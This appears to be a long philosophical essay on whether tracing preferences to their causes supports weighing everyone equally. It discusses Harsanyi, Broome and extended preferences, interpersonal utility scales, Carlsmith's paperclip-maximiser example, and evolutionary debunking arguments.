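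Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement comes from different moral ideals, although it appears to be about rational gambling. Rawls wanted to model autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, whereas Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. Harsanyi partly supports this reading in a footnote, where he says that one can defend the equal chances as the natural assumption for someone who knows nothing, or as a moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the outset.

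The footnote matters because the observer's chances become the weights. If the agent with the coin imagines a 0.9 chance of being itself and a 0.1 chance of being the stranger, it chooses exactly as it did before it imagined anything. If it imagines equal chances, it chooses as it would with weights of 0.5 each. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi saying in 1955 that averaging follows from rationality "without any additional ethical postulates". That is right once the observer has an equal chance of being anyone. But an agent that already knows who it is needs some reason to imagine equal chances, and the most obvious reason is that people should count equally.

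Harsanyi distinguishes people's personal preferences, which may favour themselves and their families, from their moral preferences, which they form by trying to set aside what they know about their own position. A rich man might prefer capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor official. Harsanyi says this isn't a moral judgement, but he doesn't say it is a mistake, and he doesn't claim that every rational person must reason like the observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* similarly treats Rawls's device as one version of "the moral point of view", alongside others such as Adam Smith's impartial spectator. An agent can agree that this is how things look from the moral point of view and still ask why it should decide from there. Some decision theorists think it should choose as if it had not yet learned its position, but that is a further claim about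 rational choice.

Giving preferences equal weight also requires a way to compare their strength across people. If Ann's wish for a holiday has a strength of 7 on her scale and Ben's has 7 on his, we can't weigh them equally until we know whether the scales match. Harsanyi suggested imagining yourself in another person's circumstances *with that person's tastes*. To judge whether a diet of fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, you have to consider how much they like fish, not how much you do. He thought such comparisons were possible in principle because the same psychological laws govern everyone, so anyone with your genes and history would have your preferences. If that is right, people with different tastes may still share an extended preference, which ranks combinations of circumstances and personal makeup.

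### Undeserved but not unjust

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), accepted much of what Rawls said about luck but rejected the conclusions Rawls drew from it. Nozick, a libertarian, thought that people can be entitled to things they don't deserve. Nobody deserves to have two working kidneys when others have none, for example, but most of us would deny that a stranger may therefore take one. Nozick thought people are likewise entitled to their talents and to what they earn with them by fair exchange. A woman may choose between two suitors partly because one is cleverer and better looking. The man she chooses did nothing to earn these advantages, and the man she rejects may be miserable, but it would be strange for him to complain of injustice.

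Nozick added that if nothing of moral importance could come from a morally arbitrary fact, nobody's existence could be morally important, because which sperm reaches the egg is a matter of chance. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from luck to equality. The view that everyone's preferences count equally gives moral importance to people who exist by luck and to preferences they have by luck, so its defenders can't also hold that nothing produced by luck is morally important.

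Nozick also asked why we should default to equality when there is no reason for anything else. If I go to one cinema and walk past the one next door, I treat their owners very differently, and I owe the second owner no explanation. It seems to be enough that I felt like going to the first.

Equality seems a sensible default in some situations. If two strangers find a cake in the woods and neither has a claim to it, an equal split seems right, since any argument one gives for taking more is also available to the other. A government that makes rules for everyone may be in a similar position, and Rawls was writing about rules of that kind. But the agent with the coin is deciding how much to care about a stranger, not dividing something it found. That decision seems closer to choosing a cinema in some ways and to sharing a cake in others. Philosophers who disagree about step 4 often seem to have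 different comparisons in mind.

The philosopher Susan Hurley raised another difficulty with using luck to support equal shares. In *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge* (2003), she argued that the aim of removing luck doesn't by itself give us a reason to equalise anything. If Ann has 20 and Ben has 4 by luck, neither is responsible for the difference. But neither would be responsible for being equal if we moved them both to 12, so we would need a separate reason to prefer 12 each.

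### Tastes that cost more to satisfy

Even egalitarians disagree about what to do with preferences that nobody chose. Suppose Ann and Ben have £60 between them. Ann likes beer and gets one unit of welfare from every pound she spends on it. Ben's family brought him up on fine wine and nothing else pleases him, so he needs £5 for each unit.

If we weigh their welfare equally and add it up, Ann should get all £60, because she gets five times as much welfare from each pound. She then has 60 units and Ben has none. If we want them to have equal money, each gets £30, which gives Ann 30 units and Ben 6. If we want them to have equal welfare, Ann gets £10 and Ben gets £50, which gives them 10 units each. A person could defend any of these divisions as treating Ann and Ben as equals.

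Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, defended equal resources in two articles called *What Is Equality?* (1981). He argued that Ben has no right to extra money for his wine. Part of his argument was about expensive tastes that people cultivate on purpose, which few egalitarians want to pay for. But he thought people also have no right to extra money for most tastes they never chose. Ben thinks good wine is wonderful and is glad he can appreciate it, so it would be odd for him to present his love of wine to Ann as bad luck. Dworkin made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he thought were more like disabilities.

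G. A. Cohen disagreed in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989). He thought egalitarians should compensate people for disadvantages they can't help, whether these come from their bodies, their finances or their tastes. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. If Paul couldn't help developing this taste, Cohen saw no reason to treat his problem differently from other kinds of bad luck. He later added that Paul can be glad of his taste and still regret its cost, which isn't his fault.

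Richard Arneson's *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989) proposes that people should face equally good sets of options, judged by the welfare they could expect from them. On this view, Ben must bear the consequences of his taste for wine if he started with the same prospects as Ann and then chose to develop it, but he has a claim to help if his parents instilled it before he had any say. Carl Knight's *Luck Egalitarianism* (2009) defends a view close to Arneson's against Dworkin's.

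I think Dworkin's argument needed to answer a reply like Cohen's later point, because someone can be glad to have a taste and still be unlucky that it is expensive. But both sides of this dispute already accept that some kind of equality matters. For them, learning how Ben got his taste can change what he is owed, but it could not have shown them that Ann owes him anything in the first place.

### What else a reflecting agent might conclude

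An agent that sees no special support for its preferences could stop caring about anything. Nagel found this response tempting but thought it rested on a mistake. If we had only a view of the world from nowhere, we couldn't tell whether anything had value. But we also know how things seem to the people in it, and once we take this into account, we find too many values, from every life at once. That may not persuade an agent that takes step 3 strictly and thinks no one has a reason to prefer anything. Such an agent could even comply with step 4 by giving everyone's preferences, including its own, an equal weight of zero.

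An agent could also keep its preferences after learning how they arose. One reader of Robin Hanson's *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, an essay on how to work out what we value, said that one can consistently admit that one's values are an accident of biology, time and place, and still apply them. He thought that, unless there are moral facts independent of anyone's mind, this is a choice like deciding whether one wants a piece of cake.

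Hanson, an economist, thinks most people absorb the values of their culture, which work well enough in familiar situations but give little guidance about very different futures. To extend those values, people have to decide which of the influences that made them they accept and which they reject as random errors. At one extreme, they could accept every influence, down to the chance events behind a particular choice. At the other, they could see themselves as products of the natural selection of genes and culture, and take success in that selection as their real aim. Everything else about them would then be a guess at how to succeed, which they should discard if it stopped working. Hanson couldn't find a principled place to stop between these extremes, and he found the first hard to accept, so he leaned towards the second.

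This starts from the same discovery as Newsome's hunch but ends far from equality, because someone trying to win at natural selection will favour their own descendants. It is also hard to accept. A commenter asked Hanson to imagine that his descendants became mouse-like animals without human intelligence, which aliens liked enough to spread across the galaxy. That would be a great success for natural selection, but most people would rather have a smaller number of intelligent descendants on Earth. A process can also produce an aim without having one. The coin gave our agent its weight of 0.9, but it had no aim for the agent to adopt. Hanson also doesn't need a single rule for sorting his influences if he can test particular values against the rest, as people do when they look for reflective equilibrium.

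Tolerance lies somewhere between keeping one's own preferences and giving everyone's equal weight. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for a version of it. (Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary machine that wants only paperclips.) He understands the appeal of preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. It offers a compromise among all wills to people who dislike imposing their own arbitrary will on the world. But he thinks it fails when applied to possible people, paperclip makers and sadists. Its supporters must decide whether to count the preferences of people who might never exist, and it seems to entitle sadists to a victim if there are enough sadists.

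Carlsmith would instead give other people's preferences some weight for their own sake, and respect certain boundaries. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. He doesn't share their aim, and thinks turning nearly all the resources in reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he wouldn't take over their gardens to put them to better use, even if he were strong enough. An agent could follow his advice and still care more about its own projects than about a stranger's, but it would have to refrain from taking the stranger's dinner even when its weights of 0.9 and 0.1 favoured doing so. Carlsmith doesn't claim that this tolerance is neutral between all values, since someone has to decide which boundaries matter and which preferences are too cruel to indulge.

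### What would make the weights equal

An agent must add something to step 3 to reach equal weight. Suppose a decision affects only A and B, with weight *w* on A's preferences and 1 − *w* on B's. If both people are equally selfish, A might use *w* = 0.9 and B might use *w* = 0.1. Step 3 allows this because neither claims a privilege that the other lacks.

The demand for agent-neutral reasons would rule it out, because it requires A and B to use the same weights. Both could still use *w* = 0.9, as a king and a devoted subject might. A further premise of anonymity, that it makes no difference which person is called A and which is called B, would exclude this. Then *w* must equal 1 − *w*, so *w* is 0.5. The agent must also hold that preferences matter, or it could ignore both people, and that it should add up the weighted preferences, or it could use maximin, which also treats (4, 20) and (20,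 4) alike.

Learning about their origins can help people accept anonymity if they had thought those origins made them count for more, as a king proud of his blood might. But an ordinary egoist thinks only that his interests matter more *to him*, and nothing about his origins shows that to be false. To persuade him, we would have to show that he needs reasons that anyone could share. Nagel tried to show this for pain, and Pearce for preferences in general, but neither relied on the premise that the egoist might easily have wanted something else.

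## Do people share one preference once the causes of their tastes are included?

Ann drinks beer and Ben loves fine wine, but if Ann had had Ben's genes and upbringing, she would love fine wine too. Harsanyi and several other economists inferred that people like Ann and Ben have the same fundamental preferences. In their view, different causes have acted on the two, and if the things they are ranking are described in enough detail to include those causes, they will rank everything the same way.

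If this is right, tracing preferences to their causes should show Ann that she and Ben agreed all along, as well as making her modest about her taste for beer. It would also provide a common scale for comparing how much each of them wants things, which is necessary for giving their preferences equal weight.

### Putting the causes among the things people rank

Ann and Ben disagree about drinks, but suppose we ask them to rank packages that each combine a drink with a palate. One package is a glass of good wine with a palate trained to enjoy it, and another is the same wine with a beer drinker's palate. Ann may well agree with Ben that the first package is better. Preferences between such packages are called extended preferences.

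Kenneth Arrow argued in 1977 that if we count everything that affects a person's satisfaction as a good, including both wine and "the ability to enjoy and discriminate", then everyone should have the same utility function. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had already described how to do this in 1972. When two people's preferences differ, something must cause the difference, so we add that cause to the things the preferences are about. Kolm thought that once we have done this for every difference, all members of a society will have one "fundamental preference". Jan Tinbergen had sketched a similar idea in 1957, and Harsanyi set it out most fully in 1977.

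Harsanyi started from his view that the same psychological laws govern everyone. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) illustrates his argument with two people who seem to disagree even about packages that combine a way of life with a taste for it. One prefers a life of adventure and a taste for adventure to a quiet life and a taste for quiet, and the other has the opposite preference. Harsanyi answered that these descriptions of the packages are incomplete, and that the two people will agree once we add the causes that produced each taste.

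### Why a shared preference would give us a scale

Economists wanted this result because they had largely rejected comparisons of one person's welfare with another's. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Arrow's 1951 claim that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If Ann ranks the things that might happen to her, and Ben ranks the things that might happen to him, we can't tell from either ranking how a gain for Ann compares with a gain for Ben.

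But some comparisons of welfare between people are obvious. If a man in a rich country gives $5 to buy a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, he loses much less than the child can expect to gain. Greaves and Lederman think that any theory of welfare that denies this is implausible, and that nobody can judge public policy sensibly without such comparisons. We have to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses to add up welfare, and we have to know who is worst off to follow maximin.

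A shared extended preference would let us do both. Say that everyone agrees on the worst package and the best one, and we score these 0 and 1. We can score any other package by finding a gamble that people think is exactly as good. If they are indifferent between a package and a 60% chance of the best one (with a 40% chance of the worst), it scores 0.6. Now suppose everybody gives these scores:

| Package | Score |
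|---|---|
| Ann's life with beer | 0.6 |
| Ann's life without beer | 0.5 |
| Ben's life with wine | 0.5 |
| Ben's life without wine | 0.2 |

Ben loses 0.3 by going without his drink, and Ann loses only 0.1. If only one of them can have a drink, giving their losses equal weight favours Ben. Ann can't complain that these numbers reflect Ben's point of view, because she assigns the same numbers.

Greaves and Lederman see no serious problem in saying that Ann prefers being Ben to being somebody else, even though Ann can't be Ben. They use an example from the philosopher John Perry, who noticed in a supermarket that someone was spilling sugar and only later realised that it was him. His new belief was about *himself*, and it made him stop and straighten the bag. Preferences can be about oneself in the same way. A man can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus while knowing that he will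 never be either, just as a sick person can prefer to be well when there is no cure. So people can have extended preferences, but it doesn't follow that they all have the same ones.

### Broome's semicolon

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that Harsanyi and Kolm confused the objects of preference with its causes. In a person's utility function U(*x*; φ), *x* stands for the things the person ranks, and φ stands for the causes that make the person rank them that way. If U rises because *x* has changed, the person prefers the new *x*, but if U rises because φ has changed, we have only moved from one set of preferences to another. The semicolon separates the two variables, and reading it as a comma mistakenly treats φ as one more thing the person ranks.

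In his example, your age *t* affects how you trade off comfort *c* against excitement *e*:

U = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

As you get older, comfort matters more to you and excitement less. We can also multiply the whole function by 100/*t*, which gives

V = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*.

At any particular age, 100/*t* is just a positive number. It is 2.5 at forty and about 1.67 at sixty. Multiplying all of someone's scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so U and V represent exactly the same preferences at every age. With natural logarithms, they give these scores to two ways of life:

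| | Age 40 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| U, comfort 60 and excitement 40 | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| U, comfort 40 and excitement 60 | 3.93 | 3.85 |
| V, comfort 60 and excitement 40 | 9.63 | 6.55 |
| V, comfort 40 and excitement 60 | 9.83 | 6.42 |

Under both functions, you prefer the exciting life at forty and the comfortable one at sixty. But as you age, the comfortable life's score rises from 3.85 to 3.93 under U and falls from 9.63 to 6.55 under V. If these changes showed which age you prefer, U would imply that you would rather be sixty and V that you would rather be forty. Since both functions represent the same preferences, neither contains any information about which age you prefer.

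Nobody would make this mistake about age, but it is easier to make when the cause of a preference is also something people care about. Broome found it in a 1978 model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. In a simplified version, the whisky a woman drank yesterday makes her want whisky more today. Her utility today might be yesterday's whisky times today's whisky, plus today's bread. If she has two whiskies and six slices of bread today, then raising yesterday's whiskies from one to three raises her utility from 8 to 12. Yaari's assumptions implied that this was good for her. But we can represent the same preferences by dividing everything by yesterday's whisky, and then her utility falls from 8 to 4. She may not care at all today how much she drank yesterday. (Yaari noticed the problem himself and avoided it in a later paper.)

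Kolm's recipe requires this kind of merging on a large scale. Suppose the weight you put on comfort depends on how much comfort you are used to, and not on your age. Someone used to 60 units will prefer the comfortable life, and someone used to 40 will prefer the exciting one. If we treat the comfort you are used to and the comfort you are considering as a single variable to work out which life is better overall, U gives both lives a score of 3.93, while V gives the comfortable life 6.55 and the exciting one 9.83. The merged scores depend on which function we started with, so they can't represent a preference that everyone shares.

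Harsanyi was right that if psychology is lawful, a single function gives anyone's preferences from their causes. But on his account people share only this function, and each person still has the preferences that their own history produces. Similarly, one formula gives the boiling point of water at every altitude, but water still boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

Broome gives himself as an example. He would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics, even on the terms British universities offered at the time, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's characteristics. He prefers this because an academic has a slight chance of adding something worthwhile to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser would have the opposite preference. He knows he would care less about knowledge if he had the adviser's values, but he doesn't have them, and he can't put his own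 values aside when he decides which combination of job and characteristics he prefers.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing preferences from predictions. If everyone knew all the laws of psychology, they would agree on what Ann and Ben would choose, and perhaps even on how satisfied each would be. But predicting that Ben will be very satisfied with his wine isn't the same as wanting to be Ben. Mongin imagines a rich, worried banker and a poor, light-hearted shoemaker who would each prefer the other's life. Even if each understands the other's life perfectly, their extended preferences are still opposed.

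This matters for anyone who hopes to argue from the contingency of preferences to equality. Ann can accept that she would have loved wine if she had grown up as Ben did, but this is a fact about what would have caused her to love wine, and knowing it need not bring her own ranking any closer to Ben's.

### If I became him completely

Broome found a different argument for shared extended preferences mixed in with Harsanyi's causal one, and thought Arrow had used it too. Suppose Ann took on all of Ben's characteristics, including his memories, values and tastes. Nothing of her own personality would be left, so living as Ben would be exactly as good for her as Ben's life is for Ben. The same would be true of anyone else in her place. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, then everyone must rank the packages in the same way.

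Broome accepts all of this except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. One could defend that assumption by saying that a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer. But then academics would be better off than financial advisers just because Broome prefers the academic's package, and his preference can hardly have that effect.

The alternative is that welfare is independent of preferences, but rational and well-informed people prefer what is better for them. On this view, Broome and the financial adviser can't both be rational and well informed. Broome finds this implausible, since she could know everything he knows and still value luxury more than he does. He doubts that there is always a fact about which of two such lives is better, and suspects that his opponents think there is because they assume that a good life consists of a single thing, such as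 happiness.

Someone who thinks that happiness is all that matters could still defend the idea of a shared preference. On their view, there is a fact about whether Ann or Ben is happier, and a rational person choosing between their lives should pick the happier one. But then we would compare Ann and Ben by their happiness, and we wouldn't need to know whether everyone shared a preference. Broome is sure that we can compare people's welfare, but thinks the basis must be something other than preferences.

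### Attempts to repair the idea

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps extended preferences but changes how people form them. Harsanyi's observer uses empathy to imagine being each person in turn. Adler argues that this has limits, because a person may have characteristics that the observer couldn't acquire without becoming somebody else. He suggests sympathy instead, meaning care and concern for the other person, which doesn't require the observer to become anyone else. He accepts that sympathetic observers will differ, so he bases comparisons on many observers instead of one common ranking.

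Greaves and Lederman object that, on this account, someone with an "extended preference" for Ann's life over Ben's just believes that Ann is better off. The aim was to use preferences to explain what makes Ann better off, and even a reasonable belief that she is better off can't explain that.

They also raise a more general problem concerning what Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, the rule that we should judge what is good for Ben by Ben's own preferences. If Ben prefers wine to beer, everybody should prefer being Ben with wine to being Ben with beer. Versions of this rule are still in use. For example, *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) applies one only to a person's own outcomes, so Ben's wishes about Ann's life don't count.

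To see why the rule is needed, take Olga, an academic, and Neil, a banker, and two possible worlds, W and Z. Olga would rather live her own life in W than in Z, and so would Neil. But everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga in Z than Neil in W, and would rather be Neil in Z than Olga in W. If we respect each person's preferences about their own life, and also any preference that everybody shares, we get a circle:

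- Olga in W is better off than Olga in Z.
- Olga in Z is better off than Neil in W.
- Neil in W is better off than Neil in Z.
- Neil in Z is better off than Olga in W.

This can't be right, because Olga in W would have to be better off than herself. The principle of acceptance prevents the circle. Olga's rankings are consistent only if she thinks Neil's life goes better in Z. But Neil thinks it goes better in W, and the principle forbids her to disagree with him about that.

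Greaves and Lederman argue that there is no attractive way to secure the principle. If being rational only requires knowing the ordinary facts and having consistent preferences, Olga can violate the principle without making a mistake. She may think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would rather be an academic and see them frustrated.

Suppose instead that rational people must also respect any facts about who is better off, but may prefer what they like where there are no such facts. They will then follow Neil's preferences about Neil's life. But whenever two rational people disagree about whether Olga or Neil has the better life, there can't be a fact about it, since one of them would be going against it. In a country of millions, somebody will disagree about almost any comparison. If even one rational person regarded education as a curse, we couldn't say that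 more of it makes one person better off than another.

The last option is to require rational preferences to match the facts about welfare exactly. All rational people then agree, but the theory is circular. Olga is better off than Neil because rational people prefer her life, and people count as rational only if they prefer the life of whoever is better off. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and that rational people are those who believe mathematical truths.

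*Extending the Original Position* (Hammond 2013) makes a more optimistic proposal. It assigns each person an "ethical type", which determines how that person ranks things and is also one of the things people rank. Hammond thinks that if each type goes with exactly one ranking, the distinction between causes and objects of preference is no longer important. But Broome denied only that having preferences about the causes of their preferences would make people agree, and Hammond says he hasn't shown that they would. He also leaves open whether anyone can construct a complete set of such types.

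Hammond shows how a single observer could arrive at a scale for comparing how much different people benefit. Suppose the observer can choose her chances of becoming each person. She values moving one percentage point of probability from being Ben without wine to being Ben with wine as much as moving three points from being Ann without beer to being Ann with beer. She therefore counts the wine as worth three times as much to Ben as the beer is to Ann. Another observer might make a different trade and so have a different scale.

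### Equal weights on unequal scales

Without a shared preference, it isn't clear what it would mean to give people's preferences equal weight. When economists derive a utility function from someone's choices, including choices between gambles, they can multiply all its values by any positive number without changing the preferences it represents, just as switching from inches to centimetres doesn't change the length of a table.

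Suppose Ann and Ben have to choose between a trip to the coast and a trip to the mountains:

| | Coast | Mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |
| Ben's utilities multiplied by ten | 30 | 50 |
| New total | 36 | 52 |

With the original numbers, the coast wins 9 to 7. After we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, the mountains win 52 to 36. Ben's preferences haven't changed, and we gave him and Ann the same weight both times. Hammond notes that we could make anybody a dictator by shrinking everyone else's numbers enough.

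The agent with the coin could exploit this to keep favouring itself nine to one. It could measure the stranger's welfare in units nine times as large, so that fifty units became about 5.6, and then give both welfares a weight of 0.5. It would make the same choices as before and could say that it was weighing everyone equally. To object, we would need a reason to think it had chosen the wrong units.

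One way to choose units using only people's preferences is relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Ann then scores the coast 1 and the mountains 0, Ben does the reverse, and the trips tie. But whenever two people disagree about which of two options is better, this rule produces a tie, even if one is trying to avoid losing a leg and the other is hoping for a slightly better lunch.

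Another approach, named after the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. The coast gets 6 × 3 = 18 and the mountains get 2 × 5 = 10. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten changes these to 180 and 100, so the coast wins on either scale. But the result depends on where each person's zero is set. If staying at home is worth 2.5 to Ben and we count only what he gains over that, his utilities become 0.5 for the coast and 2.5 for the mountains, and the mountains win 5 to 3.

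Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a more general method. They start from a 1957 complaint that we have no "outside thing" that both people can measure. In their simplest example, an extra unit of some good always adds the same amount to a person's utility, however much that person already has. If free time were like this for both Ann and Ben, we could measure what each of them wants in hours. Their theory also allows more abstract units, but it rules out many ways of scaling people's utilities together. If people's preferences follow the standard theory of gambles and are varied enough, only a few methods remain: adding up utilities as Harsanyi did, relative utilitarianism, Nash's method, and certain combinations of them.

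This is real progress because it rules out most ways of manipulating the scale. But the remaining methods can give different verdicts, and Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among them requires further economic or moral considerations. They also don't claim that their units measure what anyone feels. If Ann is rich and Ben is poor, both might value an hour of free time in the required way, but we could still doubt that the hour does them equal good.

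*Quantifying Inefficiency* goes further and derives a single set of weights from people's preferences over gambles alone. This gives a definite answer, but if we know that Ann may lose her leg and Ben only his dessert, it is hard to see why we should ignore that.

Greaves and Lederman also raise the possibility that there are basic facts about how strongly people want things. We say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If such facts exist, they would determine the right scale for Ann and Ben. But few philosophers have developed the idea, and it would require more than the rankings Harsanyi and Arrow started with.

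Even an agreed scale wouldn't guarantee equal weights. Mongin considers an observer who knows everything about what causes people's preferences but doesn't know which person he is. This observer might base his chance of being each person on how common the causes of that person's preferences are. If childhoods like Ann's are common and childhoods like Ben's are rare, he would then give Ann's preferences more weight. Mongin only sketches this version, but it starts from the same facts about causes as Harsanyi's argument and arrives at unequal weights.

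### What it would mean to help a paperclip maximiser

Clippy, the paperclip machine, doesn't share human psychology, so we can't use Harsanyi's laws to compare it with Ann. If we score Clippy's utility by the number of paperclips, a million paperclips score 1,000,000, and Ann's trip to the coast, which scores 6, hardly matters. If we score it by the tonne, the same paperclips score about 1, and Ann's trip counts for much more. We can't choose between these scales by imagining what a paperclip feels like to Clippy, because it may not feel like anything.

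It isn't clear what we would be trying to measure. Carlsmith asks what it would mean for an impartial and benevolent person to help Clippy. One answer is to promote Clippy's welfare, perhaps by giving it pleasure if it can feel any, but Clippy might willingly trade all its pleasure for one more paperclip. It doesn't make paperclips for its own benefit or anyone else's, and it may have no use for the idea of its own interests.

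The same problem arises with people. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a benefactor can give five units of pleasure each to Sally and Bob, or nine units to Sally alone. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants it for Sally too, so both would choose the nine. A benefactor who cares about total pleasure gives them five each, which only the benefactor prefers. Carlsmith thinks this looks like imposing one's will on the people one is trying to help, especially if no moral truths make the benefactor right.

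The other answer is to give everyone what they want. Helping Clippy would then mean making paperclips, perhaps in a distant place it will never see. It might even be kinder to Clippy not to build it, since it would rather have the metal turned into paperclips. Carlsmith has some sympathy for a conscious Clippy that lies awake hoping for more paperclips, and much less for an unconscious factory that makes them just as relentlessly. Yet if preferences are what count, it is hard to say why consciousness should matter.

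In the end, he accepts that a benevolent person has to rely partly on their own view of what is worth giving. He would still lean heavily towards what others want, and would give a boy the games console he is hoping for rather than the wildflower guide his grandmother would choose. A benevolent person can be impartial in the sense of being equally glad to give pleasure, knowledge or friendship to anyone who wants them. But this doesn't give equal weight to everyone's preferences, and Clippy would benefit very little from it.

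## Do evolutionary explanations undermine partiality and spare impartiality?

Unlike a fair coin, natural selection tends to produce selfish weights rather than generous ones, because animals that look after themselves and their young leave more descendants. Suppose people give extra weight to themselves and their families because evolution made them that way, but came to believe through clear thinking that everyone counts equally. Then learning about the origins of their values would give them a reason to become less partial. This argument requires only that partial values have a worse history than impartial ones, without relying on the general principle that contingent preferences lose their support.

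### The form of the argument

An evolutionary debunking argument starts with the causal premise that natural selection explains why people hold a certain moral belief. It adds the epistemic premise that natural selection spreads moral beliefs that help people reproduce, whether or not the beliefs are true. The conclusion is that people aren't justified in holding the belief unless they have other support for it.

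This doesn't mean the belief is false. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, imagines members of a cult who argue about what makes their leader so great, and then discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They no longer have any reason to think he is great in any way, though he still might be.

"Tracking the truth" is harder to define than it looks. One possible test is whether people would still hold a belief if it were false. But philosophers who believe in moral truths often think those truths couldn't have been different, so applying this test to them means imagining an impossible situation. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) instead holds that a process doesn't track the truth if we can explain the beliefs it produces without assuming that any of them are true.

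### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known argument of this kind is in the philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She begins with judgements that people in very different cultures accept, such as that we have a reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay those who treat us well. People could in principle have believed the opposite, but a creature that saw danger as a reason to approach and kinship as a reason to attack would soon have died or killed its own young. Biologists explain our concern for relatives by kin selection (relatives share many genes, so genes for helping them can spread) and our gratitude by reciprocal altruism (helping others benefits the helper if they return the favour).

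Street thinks humans and other animals inherit simple tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than complete judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". A chimpanzee may feel this about helping another that has groomed it. Humans can also put these tendencies into words, question them and sometimes reject them, and culture also influences them. Her premise is only that natural selection has had an enormous effect on what people value, and she admits the details are speculative.

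Street argues against moral realism, which Nagel accepted. Realists hold that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so they have to explain how those truths are related to the attitudes that evolution gave us. She thinks both possible answers fail.

If the realist says there is no relation, then natural selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they had ended up anywhere near it. Street thinks careful reflection wouldn't correct the errors, because we can only test a value against other values, and natural selection has distorted those too. So this realist has to accept that most of our values are probably mistaken.

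The realist could instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, much as it favoured those who could recognise leopards. Street thinks this is bad science. We have to mention leopards to explain why people are good at noticing them, because leopards killed people who failed to. But a mother who cared for her children left more descendants because the children survived, and adding that she was right to care for them doesn't improve that explanation.

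Street's solution is to give up realism. On one antirealist view, what a person has reason to do depends on what that person would judge in reflective equilibrium. There is then no coincidence to explain, because evolution shaped our attitudes and our attitudes determine our reasons. Agents who start with different attitudes may, however, end up with different reasons. This view doesn't help anyone who wants to argue from evolution to equality. If Street is right, a mother's evolved love for her child is part of what gives her a reason to favour that child, and learning where the love came from doesn't discredit it.

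Cofnas thinks Street's premise is weaker than it looks. Male lions kill the cubs of their mates' previous partners, and Street suggests that if we had evolved as lions did, we would have very different views about killing children. But there is some evidence that male chimpanzees kill infants for similar reasons. Human males may therefore have inherited the impulse, yet no society approves of acting on it. Cofnas also points out that kin selection would make me favour *my* relatives, but it isn't obvious why that would make me think *everyone* should favour theirs.

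### Debunking only one side

Peter Singer has tried to use part of this argument without accepting the rest. As a utilitarian, he thinks we should do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Many people reject this because they feel that parents are allowed to put their own children first. Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that we should discount such intuitions because they come from evolutionary pressures that have nothing to do with moral truth.

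The same objection would apply to Singer's own view if it had similar origins. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek tried to show that it doesn't have such origins in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), which takes up a problem that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick left unsolved.

Sidgwick thought he could see, on careful reflection, that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view of the universe", a principle called universal benevolence. But he found rational egoism, the principle that one should do what is best for oneself, just as reasonable. If an agent can either take ten units of welfare or give fifty to a stranger, it should take the ten according to egoism and give the fifty according to universal benevolence. Sidgwick called this conflict the dualism of practical reason and despaired of resolving it.

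De Lazari-Radek and Singer proposed three tests. An intuition has the highest possible degree of reliability if:

1. careful reflection leads to the conviction that it is self-evident;
2. other careful thinkers have reached it independently;
3. there is no plausible explanation of it as the result of evolution or another process that doesn't track the truth.

The second test reflects one of Sidgwick's own worries. In a passage that Kelly (2006) quotes, Sidgwick says that if someone denies what I believe, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in their mind than in mine, I must retreat to "a state of neutrality".

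De Lazari-Radek and Singer thought universal benevolence passes all three tests. Sidgwick and others found it self-evident after long reflection. The Golden Rule, to treat others as we would like them to treat us, appears in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist texts, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer inferred that thinkers in separate traditions had reached a similar principle. Natural selection should have worked against universal benevolence, because people who spend their resources on strangers have less left for their own children.

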